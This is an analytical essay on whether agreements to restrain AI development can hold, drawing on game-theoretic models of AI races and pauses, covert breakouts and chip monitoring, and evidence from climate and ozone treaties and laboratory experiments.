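With the payoff of a mutual race set to zero, Gan's numbers correspond to *b* = 2.2, *c* = 2.3 and *d* = 1.9 in Barrett's notation. These numbers violate Barrett's assumption that *d* is at least *b*, but that makes no difference with only two countries. Barrett's limit is then about 2.4 countries, so a treaty between two is within the limit, but adding a third with the same payoffs would exceed it.

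The terms don't have to be equal either. If the treaty let A advance in one period out of four while B always restrained itself, A's payoff would average about 2.7 and B's about 2.0. Both would still do much better than in a race, and patient countries could sustain the treaty. This leaves some room for concessions to whichever country is more reluctant to join.

### What happens if a catastrophe ends the game

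Simply repeating Gan's payoffs leaves out that a catastrophe would end all later periods. B advances during A's penance, which makes the chance of catastrophe 20 percent instead of 10. A patient country would lose a lot in a catastrophe because it puts a high value on those later periods.

Suppose the game ends if a catastrophe happens, and the discount factor is 0.9. B would then rather forgive, because returning to restraint at once is worth about 13.2 to B, while a period of penance followed by restraint is worth about 12.7.

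But A faced the same comparison when it considered breaking out. Even if A expected B to forgive everything, breaking out would have been worth 12.7 to it and complying 13.2. With these payoffs, B is unwilling to punish a breakout only when the discount factor is above about 0.80, and at those discount factors A doesn't want to break out anyway. Below 0.80, A would gain from an unpunished breakout, but B is willing to punish it, and the penance deters A at discount factors down to about 0.35.

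Two countries may therefore be able to keep a deep agreement without any punishment if each thinks advancing alone is too dangerous.

### When a breakout doesn't pay

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when this happens. They model a race between two countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks.

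Each country chooses either to proceed at a baseline pace or to accelerate and neglect risk reduction. Exactly one of them reaches AGI first, with even chances if they choose the same pace. If only one accelerates, it is more likely to win. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, representing dangers such as misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

In an example with invented numbers, finishing first is worth 10, finishing second is worth 2, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50 to 75 percent. The table shows a country's expected payoff.

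| | If the shared cost is 1 | If the shared cost is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both keep the baseline pace** | 6 | 6 |
| **It accelerates alone** | 7 | 5 |
| **Its rival accelerates alone** | 3 | 1 |
| **Both accelerate** | 5 | 3 |

When the shared cost is 1, the game is a prisoners' dilemma. When it is 3, a country does better by keeping the baseline pace if its rival does too. This is a coordination game, because the countries only have to settle on the better of two stable outcomes.

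In general, the countries face a prisoners' dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*) × (value of finishing first − value of finishing second) > shared cost,

where *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats a rival that accelerates. With the numbers above, the left-hand side is 0.25 × 8 = 2.

Gan's table can change in the same way. If the chance of catastrophe from a lone breakout were above 34 percent instead of 20 percent, a breakout would be worth less than the 2.5 from mutual restraint, and neither country would want to attempt it.

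In these examples, greater danger makes an agreement easier to keep, because a country that advances alone also faces the danger. Barrett reached nearly the opposite conclusion about large treaties, that they hold only when there is little to gain from them.

But danger can also weaken an agreement by making a country unwilling to respond to a breakout. Gan replaces the illustrative risks with risks simulated from an AI Futures Project scenario, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At the start of the pause, the leading country would then rather keep waiting than race a rival that has broken out, so its threat to race isn't credible. The threat becomes credible after about six months, once safety research has made a race more survivable. Penance wouldn't solve this problem, because a violator that didn't expect its rival to race could refuse penance and keep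 advancing.

### Repeating the race until AGI arrives

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose their pace again in each round, until one of them develops AGI and the game ends. A grim trigger can then deter a country from accelerating even in a prisoners' dilemma. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because a country that accelerates probably won't win before its rival notices and accelerates too. It also helps if, until AGI arrives, both countries earn more from ordinary AI products at the baseline pace than they would in a race.

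In the example with a shared cost of 1, suppose that earnings before AGI arrives are the same at either pace. A country that accelerates can expect 7 if AGI arrives in that round and 5 if it arrives later, when both countries are racing. A country that keeps the baseline pace can expect 6. So neither country has a reason to accelerate if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is at most a half.

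This threat has the usual weakness, since both countries would rather return to the baseline pace than keep racing. A one-round penance would avoid this weakness only if the chance of AGI arriving in a round is at most one in three. If the chance is higher, the violator prefers to keep accelerating, because AGI could arrive during its penance, while it is at a disadvantage.

### Letting the other side catch up

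In the RAND model, the countries choose between two speeds. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two rivals vary their speed continuously and respond to each other's progress. They wrote it after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI developers in September 2026 to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow down enough for safety research and institutions to catch up.

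Their rivals are firms, each of which chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A firm's capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research or how well prepared institutions are, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk may grow as that firm gets further above the threshold.

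A firm that races moves at speed 1, while a firm that paces moves along the threshold at speed *g*, which carries no risk. A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's capability increases. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together.

To compare racing with pacing, Fudenberg and Koh boil the risk down to one number, the effective hazard. It is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth in the model. They compare it with two cutoffs:

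- (1 − *g*)(α − β) is how much faster each firm's profit grows if both race instead of pacing. If the effective hazard is lower than this, both firms prefer a race.
- (1 − *g*)α is how much growth a firm gives up if it slows down to the speed of the threshold on its own. If the effective hazard is no higher than this, a firm keeps racing against a rival that always races.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. This gives three cases.

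| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| From 0.5 to 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1.0 | No | Yes |

These results hold for strategies that depend only on where the firms and the threshold are now, not on what anyone did in the past.

Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level with each other race up to the threshold and then move along it. If they are slightly above it, both pause until safety catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader may slow down or pause to let it.

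One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows why a leader would do this. The effective hazard is 0.9, so racing and pacing are both equilibria. The leader is on the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower has 0.10. The leader moves at half speed and the follower at full speed, so they draw level after 0.2 units of time and then pace together.

By the model's formulas, slowing down is worth about 0.37 to the leader per unit of its initial profit if both firms pace once the follower catches up, compared with about 0.34 if both race. If the leader expected the follower to keep racing after catching up, slowing down would be worth slightly less than racing, so the leader would race too.

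In this example, the leader would rather race forever than wait for the follower once its lead exceeds about 0.29, nearly three times what it is here. In Stafford and Trager's model of bargains over shared technology, the bargain likewise fails if the country behind is too far back.

### How this differs from penance

Pacing resembles penance in that one side holds back while the other advances, but the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model holds back whether it got ahead by cheating or by starting earlier. So nobody has to prove a violation or agree on what A owes B. That could matter a great deal, because governments would probably dispute any accusation.

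The drawback is that a violator keeps whatever it earned while it was ahead. The prospect of an immediate response from the other firm deters a breakout. If one firm speeds up when the two are level, its rival starts racing as soon as it falls behind, so the first firm gets a joint race instead of a useful lead. Pacing is harder to sustain if the firms see each other's progress only after a delay, but Fudenberg and Koh find that it can survive a short delay, and any delay if the danger is great enough.

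Fudenberg and Koh also consider the threat to race forever after any departure from pacing. They show that, as long as the disaster risk never exceeds the higher cutoff, permanent pacing is possible if and only if each firm prefers it to a joint race at every level of capability the firms will reach. This holds for a wide range of profit functions, including ones that differ between the firms. If either firm would prefer a joint race at some later stage, the agreement can't last, and both firms can work this out at the start.

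The firms could renegotiate the threat to race forever here, just as they could with Gan's payoffs. But in the main version of the model, letting the follower catch up sustains pacing without that threat, and under exactly the same condition as the threat does. Fudenberg and Koh check only that neither firm gains by changing its own plan, so they don't rule out the two firms agreeing to change course together.

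### From firms to countries

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Pacing would probably be easier for governments than for firms, because a firm in the model loses only its profits in a disaster, while governments also have their populations to worry about. They note that counting any of these wider losses would make pacing easier to support.

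Governments may also care more than firms about being ahead, which in the model makes pacing easier to sustain. If β rises from 1 to 1.9 in the numerical example, a rival's progress cancels almost all the benefit of one's own, so each side gains very little from a joint race. The lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so pacing becomes an equilibrium even when the danger is quite small. But the higher cutoff stays at 1.0, so it takes as much danger as before to rule out a race.

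Faster safety progress also helps. If the threshold moves at three quarters of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5. Faster progress may make racing less risky, but Fudenberg and Koh show that the reduced risk never outweighs the effect of the lower cutoffs.

### Why two powers might still race

Most of these models allow a race as well as an agreement. In Gan's game, mutual racing remains an equilibrium even after both countries have accepted the agreement and paid for monitoring. Abraham and colleagues find that in every game they analyse, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will want to accelerate too. Under Van Damme's theorem, a permanent race is also renegotiation-proof.

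Fudenberg and Koh can rule out permanent racing when the danger is high enough because risk in their model depends on the more capable firm. A leader that slows down makes itself safer for a while, even if its rival keeps racing. In the RAND model, both countries suffer the full shared harm as soon as either accelerates, so a country gains no safety by holding back alone.

Even in a coordination game, restraint requires some confidence that the other side will also hold back. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 3, a country should keep the baseline pace only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasize verification.

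Barrett's view of negotiation gives some grounds for optimism. He assumes that countries that can meet and talk won't settle for an outcome when they could sustain another that all of them prefer. This assumption undermines large treaties, because the punishers can agree to forgive, but it favours cooperation between two AI powers. Both prefer a payoff of 2.5 to one of 1.0, and penance lets them sustain the higher payoff, so they should be able to negotiate their way out of a race.

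The argument is weaker if the two governments disagree about the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, but acknowledge that real governments may not. Suppose A puts the shared cost of acceleration at 1 and B puts it at 3. A is tempted to break out, because it expects 7 from accelerating alone and 6 from mutual restraint. But B expects only 5 from accelerating alone, so it would rather forgive A than advance while A does penance.

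The symmetry that makes two countries a special case is then gone. B prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome, so any punishment hurts B as well as A. B might still punish A if it expected more breakouts, but A could reasonably doubt that B would. If B could persuade A that the cost is 3, A would no longer be tempted and the agreement would not need a punishment.

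## Whether real environmental treaties show the tradeoff

*The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of research on why countries join environmental agreements, reports that countries have made more than 3,000 of them. If the models of large treaties are right, few of the large agreements should be both deep and broad. According to the VoxEU column on coexisting treaties, climate negotiators have confirmed this "with depressing regularity". Harstad is more cautious because he counts only two global climate agreements, Kyoto and Paris, and thinks that is too few to learn much from.

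### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals is the treaty hardest to reconcile with the prediction. Nearly every country belongs to it, and its members have phased out the most harmful of these chemicals worldwide. Barrett himself describes this as very close to full cooperation.

He starts from the view that each rich country would have wanted a ban even on its own, in which case his limit on numbers doesn't apply to them. This view has some support, since the United States banned these chemicals in most aerosol sprays in 1978, nine years before the treaty. But it kept using them in refrigerators and much else, so it isn't clear how far it would have gone alone.

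Poorer countries had less reason to pay for substitutes, so the rich countries set up a fund to help them. Barrett argues that the payments only changed the problem, from getting rich countries to give up the chemicals to getting them to pay into the fund.

Members also restrict trade in these chemicals with non-members. Barrett thinks the threat of these restrictions was credible mainly because of leakage, which happens when production moves to countries outside a treaty. A member that blocks trade with outsiders keeps leakage from offsetting its own cuts, so it has a reason to carry out the threat. When Russia said it might not comply, the other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and Barrett reports that this worked. The treaty also includes a threat to restrict products made with the chemicals, but by 1999 members had never needed to carry it out.

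Montreal is therefore neither a clean counterexample to Barrett's repeated game nor evidence for it, because in that game no country would act alone and none can use payments or trade restrictions. Before the Kyoto negotiations, delegates suggested using Montreal as a model, and Barrett replied that its success could be repeated only if the payoffs were favourable. That claim is hard to test unless somebody estimates the payoffs in advance, since otherwise any treaty that succeeds can count as one with favourable payoffs. Someone who thinks good design can overcome free riding could also cite Montreal, since Barrett attributes much of its success to the payments and trade restrictions.

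### Kyoto and Paris

Kyoto looks much more like what the models predict. Its binding limits covered only industrial countries. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Canada left. Japan and Russia stayed in but refused to take on targets for the second commitment period, which began in 2013.

Kyoto penalized a country that missed its target by requiring a larger cut in the next period. This could work only if the country accepted another target, so a country could escape the penalty by leaving the treaty, as Canada did. Barrett warned in 1999 that the negotiators had concentrated on targets and neglected participation and enforcement, and that the treaty might never take effect or might not last. It took effect in 2005, but he was right about its weaknesses.

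The other members' response to Canada also fits Barrett's theory. The European Union and several other countries accepted new targets for the second period instead of suspending their own cuts. In his model, members of a large treaty do this when they would lose too much by punishing a country that leaves. But these governments may have wanted to make the cuts anyway, in which case Canada's departure gave them no reason to stop.

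Kyoto was also probably not deep for every country it covered. Russia's and Ukraine's economies had shrunk so much after 1990 that both countries could meet their targets without doing anything.

The Paris Agreement, which lets countries choose their own pledges, has a much broader membership. By January 2026 only a handful of countries were outside it. Iran, Libya and Yemen had never ratified it. The United States, the only country to have left, withdrew in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and had just left again. Pledges are supposed to become more ambitious every five years, but most governments missed the February 2025 deadline for the latest round, and the agreement has no penalty for missing it.

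The Paris Agreement may still have a free-rider problem despite its nearly universal membership. Barrett points out that when every country joins a treaty, each can still free ride by doing too little. Downs and colleagues give the earlier example of the Mediterranean Plan, a pollution agreement whose members reached consensus by dropping any meaningful limit on dumping. They say pollution then increased.

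The American withdrawals are harder to explain as free riding, because a country that can set its own pledge and faces no penalty for missing it saves almost nothing by leaving.

### What the ratification data show

A larger sample might reveal a pattern that three famous treaties can't. In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) examined 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to every country. They counted how many countries had ratified each one by 2006. The counts ranged from 1 to 180. Ratification makes a treaty legally binding on a country, usually after its legislature approves.

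Bernauer and colleagues recorded whether each treaty's text included certain features, such as numerical targets or a way to settle disputes. They then estimated how the number of ratifications differed between treaties with and without each feature, allowing for the treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
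| Monitoring | +6% (not statistically significant) |
| Enforcement | +6% (not statistically significant) |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Financial or technical help for any member | +79% |
| Financial or technical help for developing countries | +648% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% |
| Concerns a global or shared resource | −45% |

The result for targets supports the tradeoff, and the result for global and shared resources fits the idea that free riding keeps countries out. But monitoring and enforcement don't appear to discourage countries from joining, and treaties that offer help to developing countries receive more than seven times as many ratifications as otherwise similar treaties that don't. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that there is only very limited evidence for a dilemma, and that governments don't necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get more members.

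Bernauer and colleagues measure depth crudely, though. They record only whether a treaty has numerical targets, so one that requires a 1 percent cut counts as being as deep as one that requires a 90 percent cut. They record Kyoto as having enforcement because it created a body to monitor and enforce its goals, yet Canada could leave without a penalty. They acknowledge that most enforcement provisions may exist only on paper, which would explain why these provisions don't discourage countries from joining.

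The number of ratifications is also a poor measure of breadth. In their data, 109 countries had ratified Kyoto, far more than the 64 their statistical model predicts for a treaty with its features. Kyoto therefore counts as a fairly broad treaty with specific obligations, even though most of the countries that ratified it had no binding emissions target.

### Why the data may hide a tradeoff

Negotiators consider who will join while they are still writing a treaty. A late draft of the Paris Agreement said that developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide emission targets. The American delegation objected because a binding target might have required the Senate's approval, and the final text says "should". A study of ratifications includes only the countries that joined under the weaker text, not those that would have joined under the stronger one.

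For example, suppose negotiators are working on ten treaties, each open to 100 countries. A strict target would deter no countries from joining five of them, but would deter half the countries from joining the other five. If the negotiators include strict targets only where they would deter nobody, all ten treaties end up with 100 members. A researcher comparing the treaties would wrongly conclude that strict targets don't affect membership, when they would have halved it in five of the treaties.

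Bernauer and colleagues offer two replies to this problem. They argue that if negotiators tailored treaties to suit everyone, ratifications would not vary so widely. They also get similar results for rich and poor countries, large and small ones, and democracies and autocracies. But the variation shows only that the tailoring is imperfect, perhaps because negotiators misjudge what legislatures will accept. And all these groups of countries faced the same treaty texts, so comparing them can't show what would have happened under stricter ones.

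They accept that they probably underestimate how much specific obligations deter countries. They may overestimate the effect of financial help, because negotiators are most likely to offer it when a treaty needs many developing countries as members. The true effect may be much smaller than the estimated 648 percent. They also accept that the dilemma may arise earlier, when governments decide which problems to negotiate about.

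Later research leans a little more towards the tradeoff. Spilker and Koubi studied whether 162 countries ratified 220 treaties between 1950 and 2000, and found that countries were less likely to ratify "hard" treaties, meaning those with stricter terms. Their data come from earlier work by some of the same researchers, so this isn't fully independent confirmation. But Bellelli and colleagues describe a study by Leinaweaver (2012) of 55 agreements, which found that treaties with precise targets attracted more ratifications, perhaps because the targets made members' commitments more credible.

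The evidence does not confirm that stricter agreements lead to free riding, though Bellelli and colleagues read the research as doing so. A country that stays out of a strict treaty may be free riding, or it may have little to gain from solving the problem, and researchers can't tell which from a count of ratifications.

They also report, from their own work on a larger dataset, that countries are substantially more likely to ratify regional agreements than global ones. This fits Barrett's view of small groups and Asheim and colleagues' model of regional treaties. But neighbours also deal with each other more often than distant countries do, so they have more ways to return a favour or punish a violation. Barrett mentions both explanations, and we can't tell from the data how much each contributes.

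### Coalitions in the laboratory

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by running an experiment in which they set the terms of an agreement themselves. In Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm's *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2010), players chose whether to join a coalition that would contribute to a public good.

Under one set of rules in Dannenberg and colleagues' experiment, members had to contribute whatever was best for the coalition as a whole, and few players joined, as the membership game predicts. Another set required less of each member, which should have made joining more attractive, but it didn't attract more players. This result counts against Finus's argument that modest targets attract members.

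Under a third rule, each member suggested a minimum contribution, and the lowest suggestion became binding on all of them. If three members suggested 3, 5 and 8, each had to contribute at least 3. More players joined than under the fixed terms, and contributions rose. So players seem to have cared about who set the terms as well as how much they had to give. That would help explain why countries prefer the Paris Agreement to Kyoto, although a Paris pledge binds only the country that makes it.

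Some players still stayed out, and Dannenberg and colleagues found that the resulting inequality made members less willing to contribute. When everyone had to take part in setting the minimum, groups often came close to the best possible outcome. In a later article, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2014) conclude that a tradeoff between participation and commitment makes voluntary coalitions less effective than compulsory ones.

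Another experiment, *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012), compared coalitions that set their contributions by simple majority, qualified majority or unanimity. The voting rule affected the coalitions' depth and breadth but made no significant difference to the players' total welfare. This is roughly what we would expect if coalitions could gain depth only by losing breadth.

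### Whether people forgive a violation

These experiments test who joins, but Barrett's repeated game also raises the question of whether players who can talk will forgive a cheat. Cooper and Kühn (2014) tested this in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* with students who played in pairs.

Each pair set prices in two periods. In the first, each player got 60 if both chose the high price. A player who agreed to the high price but undercut the other got 114, while the other lost 24. In the second period, each got 120 if both chose the high price and 30 if both chose the low one.

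A player who cheated therefore gained 54 immediately. The victim could punish the cheat by choosing the low price in the second period, and if both chose it, each would be 90 worse off than if they had cooperated. The cheat could not do penance in a way that benefited the victim, so the punishment had the same weakness as the grim trigger. In theory, players who could talk before the second period should never have cooperated in the first period.

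The students played up to 20 rounds, with a new partner each time, and could not talk during the first ten. After that, 64 of them could chat before each round. Another 76 could chat both before each round and between the two periods, when they already knew whether their partner had cheated.

| | Could chat only beforehand | Could chat again after cheating |
|---|---|---|
| **Victims who still chose the high price** | 45% | 65% |
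| **The same, from round 16 on** | 39% | 75% |

Barrett is right that people tend to forgive when punishment would hurt them too, and that talking makes this more likely. Many victims forgave without a second conversation, but more did so with one, so Van Damme's view that talking is irrelevant is only partly right.

Yet cooperation stayed high among the students who could talk again. Among those who could talk only beforehand, it was lower and fell for several rounds, but then it recovered, and in the last round 72 percent chose the high price in the first period.

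Cooper and Kühn think the explanation is that victims could reproach the players who cheated them. After one player had cheated, 57 percent of the conversations included a reproach and 48 percent an apology. In rounds 15 and 16, students who could talk again still earned 35 more on average by breaking an agreement than by keeping it, but most kept it.

Governments may be less sensitive to scolding than students are, although they do make some effort to avoid public blame. A bigger problem is that the experiment used pairs, while Barrett's limit matters only with three or more players. Helland and Hovi varied group size, but their students couldn't talk. Neither experiment shows what a large group would do if its members could meet after a violation.

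Talking may matter more when players can't be sure who cheated. Fehrler reports a repeated-game experiment in which communication made players more lenient, more forgiving and better off overall. When players saw one another's actions only imperfectly, cooperation was stable only if they could talk before every round. Forgiveness can be useful when players are unsure what others did, because some apparent violations are mistakes.

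### Other explanations for the record

Domestic politics can explain some of what looks like free riding. In the United States, formal treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Spilker and Koubi found that countries whose constitutions require such a supermajority are less likely to ratify environmental treaties, and Bellelli and colleagues cite a study in which countries were less likely to ratify Kyoto if more of their institutions could block it. President Obama brought the United States into the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, which made it easy for President Trump to take the country out.

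Barrett's models treat each country as a single player with stable interests, so they don't account for a country that joins, leaves, rejoins and leaves again. A treaty could meet every condition in those models and still lose a member after the next election.

Ideas of fairness may also explain why Kyoto was narrow. Developing countries argued that rich countries had caused most of the problem and should act first, and the negotiators accepted this. The models would also have predicted a narrow treaty, but not which countries took on the limits.

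The evidence reasonably supports the claim that demanding treaties attract fewer members unless they also offer payments or penalise outsiders. Barrett's explanation for this has much less support. Nobody has measured the payoffs of enough treaties to check whether membership falls as the possible gains rise, and in the experiment that tested forgiveness most directly, cooperation continued despite it.

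## Whether an AI violation can be seen and repaired in time

In the two-power case, each country sees what the other did at the end of every period, and both can return to restraint as if nothing had happened. But a secret AI project might stay hidden for many months, and by the time a rival found it, the project's lead might be impossible to undo.

### How much monitoring deters a breakout

In Gan's model of a pause, two countries pay for monitoring, which has some chance each month of exposing a secret advance (a breakout) by either one. If monitoring exposes the breakout within the response window, the other country restarts its own program and the two countries race. Otherwise, the breakout succeeds.

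With the illustrative payoffs given earlier, a country gets 2.5 by complying, 3.2 from a successful breakout and 1.0 if its rival catches it in time. A breakout that succeeds with probability *q* is worth 3.2*q* + 1.0(1 − *q*), which doesn't exceed 2.5 if *q* is at most 68 percent. So monitoring only has to catch about 32 percent of violators in time. If the window is 12 months long, monitoring can deter a breakout even if it takes 31 months on average to expose one.

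But the monitoring needed to deter a breakout must also cost no more than either country gains from cooperating. In this example, a pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race. Gan assumes that spending 1.5 on monitoring exposes a breakout in 18 months on average. At that rate, the chance of catching a violator in time reaches 32 percent only if the window is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, the countries would rather race than pay for monitoring.

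Deterrence in this sense doesn't make a breakout unlikely to succeed. A government that broke out anyway, perhaps because it valued winning more than its rival had assumed, would still have a 68 percent chance of success. By the model's formula, cutting that chance to 10 percent with a 12-month window would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what the pause is worth to it.

### Why the window shrinks

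If the country that is behind breaks out, the window is the time it needs to catch up with the paused leader. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind but takes 12 months to catch up. At first, about four fifths of its progress comes from the leader's discoveries, but this help fades as the gap closes.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later therefore has more computing power and closes the same gap in less time.

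| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Each country's payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race. The catch-up time falls below the critical window at month 18.9, even though the follower is no closer to the leader than when the pause began. Gan calls this the agreement clock.

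How long cooperation can last depends heavily on the assumptions. In the example's 36-month pause, it can last until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, it can last until month 31.8, by which point too little time remains for a breakout to succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree to pause. If the leader needs two months to restart its program, cooperation can last only until month 10.9.

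Matched safety research moves it the other way, to month 25.5. Under this term, the follower must do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify that it does. The pause becomes safer and so more valuable, while a breakout is worth no more than before.

Countries that are more alike have less time to detect and repair a violation. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so at the baseline cost of monitoring the countries would never agree to pause. If they were also equal in capability, cooperation would depend on how long a lead has to be to decide the contest. It could last until month 12.4 if the required lead is 12 months, but couldn't start if it is six.

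These dates are not forecasts, and Gan chose many of the inputs for illustration. But within the model, the window shrinks only because computing power grows. A treaty that also stopped both countries from adding chips would stop the window from shrinking, but the countries would give up the ordinary AI services those chips would have provided.

### What Plan A would have to detect

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, Plan A, which includes a pause from 2035 to 2040. If the pause began in January 2035 and followed Gan's example, cooperation would become too expensive in the summer of 2036, or in early 2037 with matched safety research. Extending the calculation to a five-year pause with monitoring at half the cost moves that date to around the start of 2038, two years before the pause would end. After four years of pausing, the follower could catch up in about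 two months.

Plan A would also pause at a later stage than the example, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering. In the model, the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast by the time AI outperforms human scientists in every field. A pause near that level would probably leave less time to respond, unless the leader was also further ahead.

But these dates assume that the follower can run its entire normal program in secret, which Plan A's inspections are meant to prevent. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, say that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the planners' estimate that they could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records would lead to the rest. Each country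 would then move its chips to licensed sites that the other could audit.

Suppose the follower hid 1.5 percent of its chips and could not add to that hidden stock. Research speed in Gan's model rises with the square root of computing power, so the hidden project's own research would run at about 12 percent of normal speed. The model's equations then give a catch-up time of about 33 months instead of 12, and that time would not fall as the pause went on. Even with a tenth of its chips hidden, the follower would need about two years. Short catch-up times are therefore a serious problem mainly for a pause that can't keep track of chips.

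The AI Futures Project estimates that, in its scenario, a covert project would have less than a 10 percent chance of staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win. A reader of its blog objected that China would gain by signing and cheating even if its covert project failed, because the treaty would still slow the United States.

The payoffs above suggest that this objection isn't very strong. Suppose a covert project wins 10 percent of the time. Otherwise it either gets caught, which leaves the violator with 1.0, or fails unnoticed, which leaves the violator with the 2.5 from mutual restraint. A 5 percent chance of getting caught is then enough to deter the violator. But the estimates of what a covert project could hide and achieve come from the plan itself, and both may be too optimistic.

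Tracking chips also doesn't prevent every kind of violation. In *Part III* of their work on security features built into AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) note that training a new model in secret would require tampering with many chips. If inspectors tested one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. But a violator might need to tamper with only one device to get an existing powerful model out of the monitored system.

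### When a rival's progress becomes visible late

In the main version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In another version, firms use a new AI model internally for a fixed time before releasing it, so rivals learn about it late.

If one firm keeps to the safety threshold, advancing at speed *g*, a firm that secretly races at full speed, 1, gains on it at speed 1 − *g*. If the racing firm's progress becomes visible only after a lag *L*, it leads by *L*(1 − *g*) when the other firm finds out. The other firm can then race too, but the lead lasts because both now move at the same speed.

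Whether pacing survives depends on the lag and the danger. The table uses the numbers from the earlier example (α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2), with a discount rate of 3 per unit of time and a risk that is the same at any distance above the threshold. In one unit of time, the profits of two racing firms grow by a factor of about 2.7.

| Effective hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can survive |
|---|---|
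| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat to race forever after a violation sustains pacing at hazards between 0.5 and 1.0, but the two firms might agree to drop that threat.

They suggest shortening the lag by letting outside evaluators work inside the firms and report on models before release. Two rival governments could do the equivalent by letting each other's inspectors into their most advanced laboratories.

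### Inspections that threaten security

In Gan's model, monitoring costs only resources. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider that cost negligible and look instead at what inspectors might learn. In their model, one state monitors another that could arm. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better by using what it learns to attack or build up its own arms.

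If inspections could reveal cheating and nothing else, the two states could always reach a deal, no matter how tempting a breakout was or how slowly the other side could respond. The monitoring state would learn of a breakout at once and respond as it would have without a deal, so the violator would be no better off than if they had never made one. The agreement clock would not matter. It matters in Gan's model because better monitoring always costs more, and the countries eventually refuse to pay.

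Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of what inspectors might learn has blocked many agreements. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States therefore never got enough evidence that the programs had ended. During the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each superpower could monitor without the other's help.

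The problem is worse for activities that are small, quick or hard to tell apart from civilian work. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production takes place in a few large plants, but a state could make the weapons at many military bases and disguise the work as ordinary explosives testing.

Large data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors could count the chips in them without learning much else. But they might have to see a country's algorithms, models or military uses of AI to find out whether a particular training run breaks the rules. Limits on chips should therefore be easier to verify than limits on research.

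Plan A would make research transparent, so inspectors would have fewer secrets to discover. But the leading country would give up much of its lead, and in Gan's model a smaller lead leaves less time to respond.

Aarne and Petrie propose adding a processor to each AI chip that could prove how the chip had been used. This might spare inspectors from looking at the work itself. If two blocs of countries didn't trust each other's designs, each could supply its own security processor for the same device. The device would lock if the two processors' outputs didn't match.

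Political change might also make governments more willing to accept inspections. Vaynman argues in a later book that during periods of domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leadership, states that expected their rivals to deceive them sometimes take the risk of an agreement with intensive verification.

### Whether a violator can give back its lead

Finding a violation is useful only if other countries can do something about it, and with emissions they usually can. In the earlier example, where 200 countries each cut 200 units, a country that cuts only one unit reduces the world's total cuts by about half a percent for one period. Extra cuts in the next period can make up for most of the harm, because the climate responds to gases built up over decades. The violator saves money but doesn't become better able to resist punishment.

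A country that secretly advances its AI for a year gains knowledge, trained models, and possibly systems that speed up its next year of research. It can delete the models but not the knowledge. It can still give up its lead by pausing its research until its rival catches up, or by sharing what it has discovered. Both remedies require the country's cooperation, which, as in Fudenberg and Koh's example, is less likely if it is far ahead.

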